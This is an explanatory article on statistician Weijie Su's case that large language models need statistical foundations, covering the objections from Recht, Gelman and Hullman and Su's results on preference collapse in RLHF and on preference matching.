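# Weijie Su's case for statistical foundations of large language models

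## Su's case that language models need statistics

Weijie Su, a statistician at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that large language models (LLMs) need statistical theory. An LLM is a neural network, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then generate text. Su considers an LLM a statistical object because it depends on data and generates text partly at random. He also thinks that LLMs will stay too complex for anyone to derive their behaviour from first principles. He therefore argues that steering these models towards human wishes, watermarking their output and measuring their abilities call for statistical methods.

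Su studied mathematics at Peking University and earned a doctorate in statistics at Stanford in 2016. Wharton's faculty page, *Weijie Su*, now lists him as a full professor. In 2026 he won the Presidents' Award of the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS), given each year to a young statistician. The citation in COPSS's *Presidents' Award* lists the statistical foundations of generative AI first, followed by data privacy in the 2020 US census, peer review in machine learning, optimization, and the theory of deep learning. According to Yap (2026), in *PKU Alumnus Su Weijie Wins Statistics' Top Honor, the COPSS Presidents' Award*, Su took leave from Wharton three months after the February award announcement and moved to OpenAI, hoping to contribute to a mathematical theory of AI.

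Su presented an early version of his case in April 2025, in a University of Wisconsin seminar talk titled *Do Large Language Models Need Statistical Foundations?* He gave two reasons for a statistical approach, the randomness of text generation and the opacity of the networks, and illustrated them with his own work on alignment and watermarking. He set out the full case in a paper, *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (Su, 2025), first posted on 25 May 2025. By the time he spoke at MIT in October and at Harvard in November, he had added the evaluation of LLMs as a further example, to be covered if time allowed. He revised the paper in January 2026 after comments from an associate editor and two referees, and The Annals of Applied Statistics (2026) published it in March, on pages 724 to 743 of volume 20, under the heading "Prospective Paper". The heading fits because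 the paper argues for a programme of research and contains no new theorem or experiment. Su gave the talk again on 2 August 2026 in the journal's invited session at the Joint Statistical Meetings (JSM, *Weijie Su*, 2026), three days before he received the COPSS award there.

### How a language model writes

An LLM reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program draws one token at random according to this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. For example, after "The weather today is", a model might give "sunny" a probability of 0.4 and "cold" a probability of 0.2, with the remaining 0.4 spread over thousands of other tokens. Two runs from the same prompt can draw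 different first tokens, and every later distribution then differs too, because each one depends on all the text before it.

Statisticians call the next-token distribution a multinomial distribution. Sampling a token is like throwing a loaded die with one face for each token, and the network changes the probabilities before every throw. Several of Su's proposals rely on the fact that someone who knows only the probabilities, and not how the network computed them, can do a good deal of statistics with the sampled tokens.

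### Two kinds of statistics

Whether LLMs need statistics depends on what "statistics" means. Su distinguishes predictive algorithms from inferential statistics, drawing on Leo Breiman, whose 2001 article on the "two cultures" of statistics contrasted data modelling with algorithmic modelling, and Bradley Efron, who in 2020 separated prediction from "estimation and attribution". A predictive algorithm, such as a random forest or a neural network, only has to predict well, and its user needs no model of how the data arose. Inferential statistics estimates quantities that a person can interpret and reports how uncertain the estimates are. Given the records of patients who did and did not take a drug, a predictive algorithm forecasts who will recover, while an inferential analysis estimates how much the drug raised the recovery rate and gives a range for that estimate.

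Su grants that LLMs are predictive algorithms by design, but he argues that they would still benefit from inferential statistics. This is a much stronger claim than saying they would benefit from statistics in general.

One of Su's opening arguments supports only the general claim. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that lasting progress in AI has come from more computation and more data, and seldom from building human knowledge into the machine. Sutton wrote that "statistics and computation came to dominate the field". Su cites the essay as a straightforward argument for statistics, but acknowledges that Sutton used the word broadly enough to include neural networks. Read that way, the essay supports the predictive side of statistics. It may count against the inferential side, since a small model whose parameters a statistician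 has chosen for their meaning resembles the hand-built systems that, in Sutton's account, were repeatedly outperformed. The narrower claim therefore depends on Su's two main arguments.

### Language models as statistical models

Su's first argument begins with LLMs' dependence on data. Older predictive methods often needed an expert to decide which features of the data to use. LLM developers choose and clean the text and design the network, but they don't write rules of grammar or meaning into it, so what the model can do depends largely on its training text. Su points to scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the amount of data and computation used to train it, and to the large industry that now produces annotated examples for the later stages of training. He also notes that companies that publish a model's parameters almost never disclose the make-up of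 its training data, which he takes as a sign of how much the data matter. This secrecy is weaker evidence than the scaling laws, because fear of copyright suits would also explain it.

Smaller neural networks depend on data too, so Su adds two features that he thinks set LLMs apart. The first, which he calls "anything as numeric", is that an LLM turns prose, code and mathematical notation into long lists of numbers, transforms them, and turns the result back into text. Material that statisticians once had to code by hand before analysing it becomes almost as easy to process as a column of figures in a regression. The second feature is random generation. Earlier neural networks mostly did classification, in which each image had one right label. A question to an LLM has many acceptable answers, and Su considers randomness almost necessary for modelling human language, which rarely follows a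 fixed path.

Su concludes from these features that LLMs are closer to the inferential tradition than other predictive algorithms are, and that statisticians can treat them as statistical models. The practical consequences he draws are easier to assess than whether LLMs deserve that label. If an LLM's abilities come from its data, developers will want to know which data produce which abilities. If an LLM can give different answers to the same question, a doctor who consults it needs to know how far to trust its answer. Randomness also makes it possible to watermark text with a hidden statistical signal that someone with the key can later detect.

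Su's argument establishes that LLMs raise statistical questions, but it does less to show that they belong with inferential models. Decades before the present models, much simpler programs that counted word sequences also produced text at random, and a user can remove most of the randomness from an LLM by always taking the most probable token. Random output also doesn't make the network's parameters any easier to interpret, and Breiman's data modellers wanted interpretable parameters. In Su's examples, a person does the inferential statistics by treating the LLM as a source of data and fitting a second, simpler model to its output.

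### Language models as black boxes

Su's second argument is that this outside view is often the best one available. He observes that a science relies more on statistics when its practitioners understand less about the mechanisms they study. Classical physicists can deduce what a system will do from well-established laws, so they use data mainly to confirm a theory or to estimate a constant in it. Neuroscientists face a vast number of interacting unknowns, so they have to look for patterns in observations and test hypotheses against them without a full account of the mechanism. Su groups LLMs with the brain, as black boxes that people study through inputs and outputs because the inner workings are unknown or too complex to analyse.

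The builders of an LLM know its architecture and can see the value of every parameter, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But as Su says, they lack a straightforward interpretation of those parameters.

Su gives two reasons to think the condition will last. The first is the complexity and scale of the models. The Transformer, the architecture of almost all commercial LLMs, combines several kinds of component that interact across billions to nearly trillions of parameters. This size seems hard to avoid, since Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that neural networks that meet certain regularity conditions must have a very large number of parameters, and in practice performance has kept improving as models grow.

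Su's other reason is that no single design is the correct one. Simplified Transformers work well, and so do versions that send each token through only some of the network's parts. Quite different architectures, such as the state-space model Mamba, have shown promising or competitive results. Optimizers, the procedures that adjust the parameters during training, vary too, and Su lists Adam, stochastic gradient descent, Shampoo and Muon among those that have worked. He mentions a hypothesis popular among AI researchers that Adam does well partly because people kept the architectures that happened to suit it. He thinks a field that advances by this sort of trial and error is unlikely to arrive at closed-form laws.

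The variety of designs is the less persuasive of the two grounds. Gases made of very different molecules obey nearly the same law relating pressure, volume and temperature, and physicists found that law without tracking individual molecules. If different architectures perform similarly, the reason could be a simple regularity they share. Scaling laws look somewhat like such a regularity, although Su would reply that researchers found them by fitting curves to data, which is the method he recommends.

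Su expects the leading models to remain black boxes, a view he calls the "hypothesis of perpetual black-box state-of-the-art models". Developers keep changing these models to improve performance, and theory trails behind. Su sees this pattern from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, to the present, and believes the gap is widening. He acknowledges work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace the computations inside a network, but says its results take a lot of resources to obtain and are usually partial.

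The hypothesis concerns whichever models are the best at the time. It would still hold if researchers came to understand a 2025 model completely, provided that the leading models of the day were still opaque. It would fail if understanding of one generation carried over to the next, or if theorists began to work faster than developers. Su offers a trend of about fifteen years as evidence that neither will happen, so the hypothesis is a forecast, as its name implies.

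If the forecast is right, people who want to understand an LLM must vary its inputs, record its outputs, take whatever measurements they can in between, and fit an approximate model to the results. Su invokes the statistician George Box, who held that all such models are wrong but some are useful. Su writes that for many problems statistics is "sometimes perhaps the only viable approach". This is a much stronger claim than the "benefit" he promises in his abstract. In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, remarked on a similar gap between "benefit" and the "need" in the paper's title.

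Su needs one more premise to get from black boxes to inferential statistics, because an engineer could study an opaque model with another opaque model, for example by training a second neural network to predict the first one's mistakes. That approach would be empirical and data-driven, but purely predictive. Late in the paper, Su says that some uses of LLMs demand stability, robustness and interpretability, and that these call for smaller probabilistic models whose terms a person can understand. His case for inferential statistics is therefore strongest where someone has to justify a conclusion about an LLM to other people, and weaker where a developer only wants the model to perform better.

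### The research agenda

Su sorts the work he has in mind into four groups with three topics each.

| Group | Topic | What statistics would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Human feedback | A model of people's preferences, and a good choice of which comparisons to collect |
| | Privacy and unlearning | Limits on how much a model reveals about its training data, and checks that it has forgotten what it should |
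| | Fairness | Measures of bias between groups of people |
| Generative interface | Watermarking | Tests for a hidden signal in generated text |
| | Speculative sampling | Faster generation with the same next-token distribution |
| | Tokenization | Better rules for cutting text into tokens |
| Assessment of behaviour | Uncertainty and calibration | Guarantees on error rates, and stated confidence that matches accuracy |
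| | Evaluation | Error bars on test scores, and tests that need fewer questions |
| | Hallucination | Estimates of how often a model makes up facts, and bounds on how rare this can become |
| Data | Mixture and attribution | Links from training data to abilities and to particular outputs |
| | Synthetic data | Control of quality and variety when models train on generated text |
| | Scaling laws | Forecasts of performance from a model's size and its amount of data |

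Su points out that many of these topics need little computing power, and often only paid access to an existing model, so university statisticians can work on them. Three of the twelve topics show how statistics is used.

The data-mixture problem is to decide what proportions of web text, code, books and scientific papers to use in training a model. Developers know that more code tends to improve a model's programming, but how the mixture affects most other abilities is largely unknown, and no company can afford to train a full-size model on every possible mixture. Su favours regression, in which a developer trains many small models on different mixtures, fits an equation that relates the mixture to performance, and uses it to choose the mixture for the large model.

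Scaling laws answer a related question, how large the model and its training set should be. A form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. The two fractions shrink as the model and the data grow, so a company can fit the curve to small runs and forecast the loss of a large one. The law also puzzles theorists, because classical statistical theory predicts that improvement will level off once a model is complex enough for its data. Su notes that researchers have not seen this happen, even in extremely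 large models.

Speculative sampling speeds up generation by having a small, quick model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in less time than it would take to write them one by one. If the large model gives a drafted token probability $P$ and the small one gives it probability $Q$, the program keeps the token with probability $\min\{1, P/Q\}$. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the small one, in proportion to the difference. The output then follows the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the large model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The program drafts "cat" 80% of the time and keeps it three times out of four, so it outputs "cat" 60% of the time. It drafts "dog" the other 20% of the time and always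 keeps it, and it replaces every rejected "cat" with "dog", which brings "dog" to 40%. The speedup depends on how often the program keeps drafted tokens, and so on how closely the two models' distributions agree.

Researchers at Google and DeepMind invented speculative sampling, which uses a form of rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. OpenAI and DeepMind also developed scaling laws for LLMs. These examples support Su's claim that statistical ideas improve LLMs, but they also show that AI companies can find and apply such ideas without waiting for statistics departments.

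### The appeal to statisticians

Su does not expect the twelve topics to merge into one theory. If the leading models remain black boxes, he reasons, a "grand statistical foundation" for them is unlikely, and researchers will work from the bottom up, one problem at a time. He predicts a "mosaic" of specialised methods, both inferential and predictive. He is therefore describing a collection of tools that share a style of reasoning, which is less than the word "foundations" in his title suggests. He also hopes that work on LLMs will advance statistics itself. Studies that scanned whole genomes for links to disease led to new statistical methods for data with very many variables, and he thinks LLMs could have a similar effect.

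Su closes by warning fellow statisticians not to wait for the field to settle down or for its problems to become well defined. Young computer scientists often have substantial training in statistics, and in the meantime they may solve those problems on their own, perhaps with less rigour. Better methods that arrive late may then fail to replace the ones already in use, because companies will have built products and habits around them.

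Others in the profession share the worry. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Statistics at the Crossroads* (2025), a presidential address, describes a choice between leading in the era of AI and being left behind. In December 2025, Stats & Data Science Views announced a special issue of the journal *Stat*, *Statistics for Large Language Models and Large Language Models for Statistics* (2025), with Su, David Banks of Duke University and Linjun Zhang of Rutgers University as guest editors. Su has made the point more strongly in the press than in the paper. When COPSS announced the award, he told the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that statistics was turning from a tool of data analysis into a core theoretical basis for AI that people can trust, interpret and use safely (Jiang, 2026, *重磅!中国学者斩获统计学界“诺贝尔奖”*).

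Su's two arguments, if they succeed, show that LLMs need statistics. His warning introduces a separate claim, that they need statisticians, which he bases on the extra rigour he expects the profession to bring.

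## Objections to the case, and Su's replies

Most of the public debate about Su's paper took place on blogs in 2025. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, recommended the paper in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, a post on Gelman's blog. She found some of Su's finer points arguable and his account of particular applications thin, but thought he spoke for a growing number of statisticians, computer scientists and economists. She also wondered why some machine-learning researchers still dismiss classical statistics, and linked to a post that called efforts to get more uncertainty reported "a weird obsession with statistics".

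Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had written that post, and he replied to Hullman on his own blog on 15 July 2025. He didn't go through Su's arguments, but his reply bears on Su's case because it concerns the whole record of statistics in machine learning.

### Recht on how machine learning advanced

Recht agrees that machine learning is statistical prediction. He objects to what he loosely calls classical inferential statistics, meaning the use of the law of large numbers and the union bound to make claims about how a method will perform on new data. He includes significance tests and error bars but leaves Bayesian statistics aside.

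Suppose that a researcher tests $k$ image classifiers, all fixed in advance, on $n$ randomly chosen images. By the law of large numbers, each measured error rate settles towards the true one as $n$ grows. To cover all the classifiers at once, the researcher adds up their separate chances of a misleading result, which is the union bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured error rate then lies within

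$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 2.3 percentage points, which is useful to know.

The same reasoning stops being useful when applied to training, because training chooses among all the networks that the parameters could encode. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and learned from about 1.2 million images. At 32 bits per parameter, $k$ is 2 to the power of 1.9 billion, and the margin is more than 2,000 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the formula gives no information about a network that did very well on new images. Anyone who had followed it when designing the network would have built a far smaller one.

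Recht thinks this has happened repeatedly. He argues that the field would have built nothing if it had followed classical guidelines, and that since 1960 theorists have mostly been trying to catch up with practice. Even judging a model on held-out test data came from practitioners, and he says statistics doesn't explain why it works so well. He credits the field's progress to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share their data, rerun each other's code and compete on common tests. A reader who doubts a result can try the code, which Recht values more than ninety pages of robustness checks. When Hullman asked the critics how else they would align claims with evidence, Recht answered that he would require open models, open data and open code, and nothing else.

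Other people dispute parts of this history. A commenter under Gelman's post, *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, argued, much as Recht does, that LLMs succeeded even though statistical theory implied that models with so many parameters shouldn't work. Gelman replied that this overlooks decades of statistical research on exactly such models. Another commenter traced LLMs back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who estimated simple language models and generated text from them in 1948. These replies show that LLMs owe something to statistics in the broad sense, which Recht never denied, but they do less to defend the classical guarantees he was attacking.

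Some statisticians share his impatience. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records a town hall at the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, where Su was not on the panel. Eric Xing, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, told the audience that LLM developers had succeeded while ignoring statistical norms. They assume little about how the data are distributed, use low-precision arithmetic, drop data points that crash the computation, and keep adjusting the model after its main training. Xing warned against fixating on abstract terms, including uncertainty quantification. Abel Rodriguez, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, called uncertainty quantification a clear strength of statistics, though he admitted that statisticians struggle to explain to outsiders why it matters.

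Xihong Lin of Harvard said at the town hall that bias matters much more than variance in big data. Lin's example was scores that predict disease from a person's genes, which researchers have developed mostly from people of European descent. Lin said the scores are about 50% as accurate in Asian populations as in Europeans, and about 25% as accurate in African populations. More European data would narrow the error bars but wouldn't correct the bias. Recht also holds that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, but Lin's point complicates his view because Lin is a statistician describing a problem that statisticians study.

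Recht's criticism therefore covers only part of what Su defends. Much of Su's agenda, such as the regression on data mixtures, doesn't rest on the bounds Recht rejects. Su also accepts part of Recht's alternative. He calls the sharing of data and code vital to progress and cites David Donoho, the Stanford statistician who coined the phrase "frictionless reproducibility". Hullman complained in a comment on Gelman's post that Recht had made a straw man of her by implying that she wanted more of the statistics in the NeurIPS conference's checklist for authors.

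Su and Recht still disagree about closed models. Su recommends studying them from outside, through paid access. Recht regards clever prompting of a proprietary model as research on how people interact with a commercial product, and he thinks that even a model with published parameters can teach only so much while its training text is secret. His standard suits research meant to produce lasting results. But a hospital that has to decide this year whether to use a closed model can't wait for the company to publish its data, and it needs to know how often the model is wrong even if the next update makes the answer out of date.

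### Whether "need" is the right word

Gelman thought both sides had exaggerated. Recht, he wrote, had gone from the reasonable view that LLMs don't need new statistical foundations to calling statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules". Su had gone from saying that LLMs would "benefit" from such foundations to saying that they "need" them. LLMs already exist and serve many purposes, and Gelman expected them to keep succeeding even if all systematic research on them stopped. He considered new statistical ideas useful and perhaps important, but not necessary.

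Su, writing as the paper's author, replied in the comments that he used "need" to mean a prerequisite. He said an LLM is valid for certain applications only if it meets criteria such as trustworthiness. He therefore counts trustworthiness as part of the model's purpose, and a model without it fails its primary purpose. He added that because LLMs are inherently random, deterministic checks can't assure or verify their trustworthiness, so people have to rely on statistical frameworks for guarantees.

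This means the need for foundations depends on how the model is used. Gelman is right that a model needs no further foundation to suggest ten ideas for a birthday party, since the user can read them and pick one. Su's claim concerns people who will act on an answer they can't easily check.

Randomness is also a weaker reason for statistical foundations than Su suggests. Some random systems produce work that a deterministic check can verify completely. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written, in eleven days, the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Chinese technology outlet Jiazi Guangnian (2026), in *甲小姐对话苏炜杰*, listed it among the year's advances in mathematics by AI. Lean's checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how much chance went into writing it. Moreover, a user who switches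 the randomness off still doesn't know how the model will answer a question nobody has tried.

People need statistics to draw conclusions about answers they haven't checked from answers they have. If doctors check a model's replies to 300 randomly chosen questions and find no dangerous error, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% they would find no errors in 300 replies only 4.9% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). Without an inference of this kind, checking those 300 replies would not support a conclusion about the next patient. Su's reply succeeds to that extent, and it would also succeed for a deterministic model.

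The calculation is also very old, so the reply doesn't by itself show a need for new theory. New theory becomes useful when the simple assumptions fail, for instance when users change their questions in response to earlier answers, when someone tries to provoke errors, or when the company alters the model after the test. Su raises several such problems in his paper but doesn't mention them in his reply to Gelman.

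The reply also does not show a need for statisticians. Donoho and colleagues recorded that, at the town hall, Lin described computer scientists as willing to put time into learning statistics and asked whether statisticians should do more to learn engineering. Rodriguez said that statisticians still lack fairly simple software skills, and that they are better at examining one dataset in depth than at thinking about systems that run repeatedly without expert supervision. An LLM in a hospital would be such a system.

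Su made a separate argument for people with theoretical training in a June 2026 interview with the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), *独家专访｜苏炜杰加入OpenAI*. He said that leading AI companies now have mature infrastructure and coding agents do much of the programming, so the scarce skills are proposing good hypotheses, designing experiments, defining evaluations and judging which ideas will work at scale. He added that models have become hard to tell apart in ordinary conversation, and that further gains will depend on understanding data, generalization and the uncertainty of evaluations. He had just joined OpenAI, so he may have been well placed to know, but he was also explaining his own choice. Physicists and applied mathematicians, whom he named among the people moving into AI, also have the training he describes.

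### How black the box is

Su's more ambitious claim, that statistics may be the only viable approach to many problems, depends on LLMs remaining black boxes, a premise that interpretability research tests. Su concedes in the paper that if LLMs became transparent enough for a purely mechanistic analysis, statistical approaches to his topics might no longer be needed.

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to produce particular answers. When the model wrote rhyming verse, for example, Anthropic's researchers found candidate rhyme words for the end of a line active inside the network before it started writing that line. The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fits Su's description of such results as local or partial.

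Even a full account of a model's parts might not let anyone predict what the model will do, because each answer depends on a very large number of parts acting together. Similarly, someone can know nearly every word in a language and still be unable to predict what the next speaker will say. Su cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that some complex systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no simple rule gives their behaviour in advance. Nobody has shown that LLMs are irreducible in this sense, but labelling their parts wouldn't settle whether they are.

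Interpretability research is a bigger threat to Su's forecast that the leading models will always be black boxes. The forecast would be doubtful if methods that explain one generation of models also explained the next. Results for a single model can't establish that, so researchers would need to repeat them on newer and larger models.

Su may also have conceded more than he had to. Even someone who understood every part of a network would have to learn from data what answers people prefer and what questions users will ask, since neither is a fact about the model. Most of his agenda would therefore still apply if LLMs became transparent, though he could no longer claim that statistics is sometimes the only way to study them.

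### A theory of AI, or a mosaic

In the paper, Su writes that a comprehensive mathematical theory of how LLMs work will probably meet fundamental obstacles, and he predicts a mosaic of separate methods. He was more hopeful about theory in his 2026 interviews, where he spoke for himself and not for OpenAI. When Leiphone asked whether mathematics could give the exact trade-off between a model's alignment and its abilities, he compared a large model to a huge physical system. He said theory tends to guide practice successfully at the smallest scales, as in work on optimizers such as Muon, and at the largest, as in scaling laws. The scales in between are difficult because data, model, tasks and human feedback interact there. In his view physics has the same pattern, since it has had great success in particle physics and cosmology but much less in explaining living things.

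This can be reconciled with the mosaic. Human feedback, fairness, hallucination and data mixtures all belong to the middle region, where Su expects theory to struggle, so a patchwork of statistical methods could cover the middle while more general theories cover the two ends. But the interview is in tension with one of the paper's arguments. In the paper, Su lists Muon among many optimizers that work, as evidence that the field advances by trial and error and is unlikely to arrive at neat laws. In the interview a year later, he offers research on Muon as an example of theory succeeding.

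Su was also cautious about the large scale, telling Leiphone that he does not expect a complete answer on whether scaling laws have an absolute limit, because data is not a well-defined variable. Two datasets of equal size can differ in how much information they hold, how well they cover rare cases and how easily their contents can be verified. In the formula for the loss, $D$ is only the number of tokens, so a law fitted to one collection of text may fail on another. Scaling laws, his best example of large-scale theory, therefore depend on data quality, which belongs to the difficult middle.

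The introduction to Jiazi Guangnian's interview, recorded in August 2026, says Su has always wanted to build a mathematical theory of AI. The interviewer asks whether such a theory could explain and predict the behaviour of large models as physics does for physical systems, and whether it could guide development and lower the cost of training. These are the interviewer's words, and Su could have this long-term aim while doubting that anyone will achieve it soon. Still, a theory that predicted the behaviour of the leading models would refute the paper's forecast that they will remain black boxes. Su's reasons for a mosaic are best read as a judgement about current methods, and he is working towards a theory that would make some of those reasons obsolete.

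### Who can do the work

Hullman also pointed out that some of Su's problems arise because companies keep their models secret, and not only because the models are complex. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Su invites statisticians to help owners of proprietary models limit how well competitors can do this, but Hullman said she would much rather work on uncertainty or watermarking than on ways to avoid sharing knowledge. She added that secrecy about training data makes it harder to theorize about which data produce which abilities. Su's call for methods to detect unannounced changes to a model also responds to a problem created by secrecy, since companies could announce the changes.

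For such problems, a company could disclose what a statistician would otherwise have to infer. This supports Recht's demand for openness. It also weakens Su's analogy with neuroscience, because nobody is withholding the brain's design from neuroscientists. The rest of the agenda would still be needed, since even developers with full access to a model's parameters and training text wouldn't know from these alone how often it will mislead a patient.

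A lack of computing power limits outsiders too. Su's paper presents many of his topics as needing little enough computing power for university statisticians to study, but he told Leiphone that his own university group had proposed many ideas about AI algorithms and could hardly test them in large experiments because it lacked computing power and infrastructure. A leading AI company doesn't have that problem, he said, and the basic questions he had long cared about now arise there in real systems at very large scale. The immediate prompt was a video call in December 2025 from Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had followed Su's work on optimization for years. Su's paper cites Bubeck's theorem about the size of neural networks.

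The two statements are consistent because they concern different work. A statistician can design a watermark test or measure a model's calibration with samples of its text, but testing whether a new optimizer or data mixture works, or a scaling law holds, for large models eventually requires training them. Universities can therefore pursue the parts of Su's agenda that involve evaluating a finished LLM, while research on how training produces its abilities depends increasingly on companies that rarely disclose their data.

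## What statistical theory has added to alignment and watermarking

In his talks, Su illustrates his case with alignment (steering a model towards what people want) and watermarking. He and his co-authors have proved theorems about both. Readers can use these results to check whether theory has found faults that engineers had missed or given guarantees they lacked.

### How preference training loses the minority

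The standard method of alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. From many such comparisons they train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

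$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_2 - r_1}}$$

The developers then adjust the LLM to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference model, usually the same LLM before this stage. If $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the LLM gives answer $y$, they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the LLM's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Earlier researchers had already derived the exact solution:

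$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, with Su as a co-author, examined what this solution does when people disagree. Suppose that people who ask for a drink suggestion prefer coffee to tea by 70% to 30%, and that the reward model has learned this split perfectly. The formula then gives these results:

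| Reference model (coffee/tea) | $\beta$ | How often the tuned LLM suggests coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 70% |
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 99.98% |
| 90/10 | 1 | 95% |
| 10/90 | 1 | 21% |

A small $\beta$ exaggerates the majority, because dividing the scores by 0.1 raises the 7:3 odds to the tenth power. A lopsided reference model also distorts the split, and in the last row it overturns the majority. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and an even reference model, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% for the majority.

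Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. Other researchers had already found LLMs giving more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion on a question. Many blamed the reward model, either because a single score is too crude for varied preferences or because developers had too little data to train it well. Xiao and colleagues showed that the bias remains even with a perfect reward model, so better preference data can't remove it. Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same broad family can't remove it either. Stopping the training early, which OpenAI appears to do, reduces the bias but doesn't correct the training objective.

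This is a good example of using theory to find a fault. The algebra is short and the solution was already public, but people who had seen models collapse were looking for the cause elsewhere.

### Restoring the split

The remedy is to drop the reference model and reward variety directly, by replacing the penalty with the entropy of the LLM's answers, the average of $-\ln \pi(y|x)$. In the drinks example, the scores equal $\ln 0.7$ and $\ln 0.3$ plus a shared constant $c$. If $p(y)$ is the share of people who prefer answer $y$, the new objective is

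$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,[\,r(y) - \ln \pi(y)\,] = c - \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

The last sum is the KL divergence between the LLM's probabilities and people's preferences. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two agree, so the best LLM suggests coffee 70% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. They proved that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, no other penalty that depends only on the prompt and the answer's probability achieves it. Engineers had long used entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning, but they tuned the weight for performance, whereas the theorem fixes it at one.

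The theorem also assumes that the LLM can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. When the researchers applied the method to OPT-1.3B, a small open model, it produced unnatural text. The text's perplexity, which is usually lower for more natural text, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. This is probably because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model trained on sensible answers can't score nonsense reliably. The researchers therefore applied the entropy term only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

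They tested this version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a public dataset with 112,000 training examples. They measured the divergence between the LLM's relative probabilities for pairs of answers and the reward model's preferences between them, where zero is a perfect match. In the best results, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT (41%). With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best Llama version improved only from 1.53 to 1.33.

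In the Llama run with the 29% gain, the average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and the measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the new term was meant to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their restriction to probable answers caused the drop in entropy. The experiments therefore show that two small models agreed more closely with a reward model, but not that users would see a wider range of opinions.

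Preference matching can also match answers without matching opinions, because the theorem treats every string of words as a separate answer. Suppose an LLM can phrase a recommendation for coffee in one way and a recommendation for tea in ten ways, and people prefer the coffee answer to each tea answer by 70 to 30. Preference matching gives the coffee answer a weight of 7 and each tea answer a weight of 3, so the LLM recommends coffee only about 19% of the time. Matching the proportions of opinions would require first grouping the answers by meaning.

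### When a split is worth keeping

Xiao and colleagues ask for a model to match the split in raters' preferences only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion. If 30% of raters prefer a false statement about a drug, the model shouldn't make that statement 30% of the time. However, their training objective doesn't distinguish prompts that have a correct answer from those that depend on opinion, so a developer would have to separate them by other means.

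Random error causes a similar problem. A 70/30 split can come from a divided public or from raters who all slightly prefer coffee and often click the wrong button, and the Bradley–Terry model treats the two cases alike. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to noise. When disagreement comes from error, exaggerating the majority preference can help by correcting individual mistakes, as a majority vote does.

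Slocum and colleagues therefore let the developer weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately. The entropy term has weight $\alpha$, and the term that keeps the LLM close to the reference model has weight $\beta$. Standard RLHF sets the two weights equal. With $\alpha = 1$, the LLM reproduces people's preferences, apart from the influence of the reference model. Their method worked best between these two settings.

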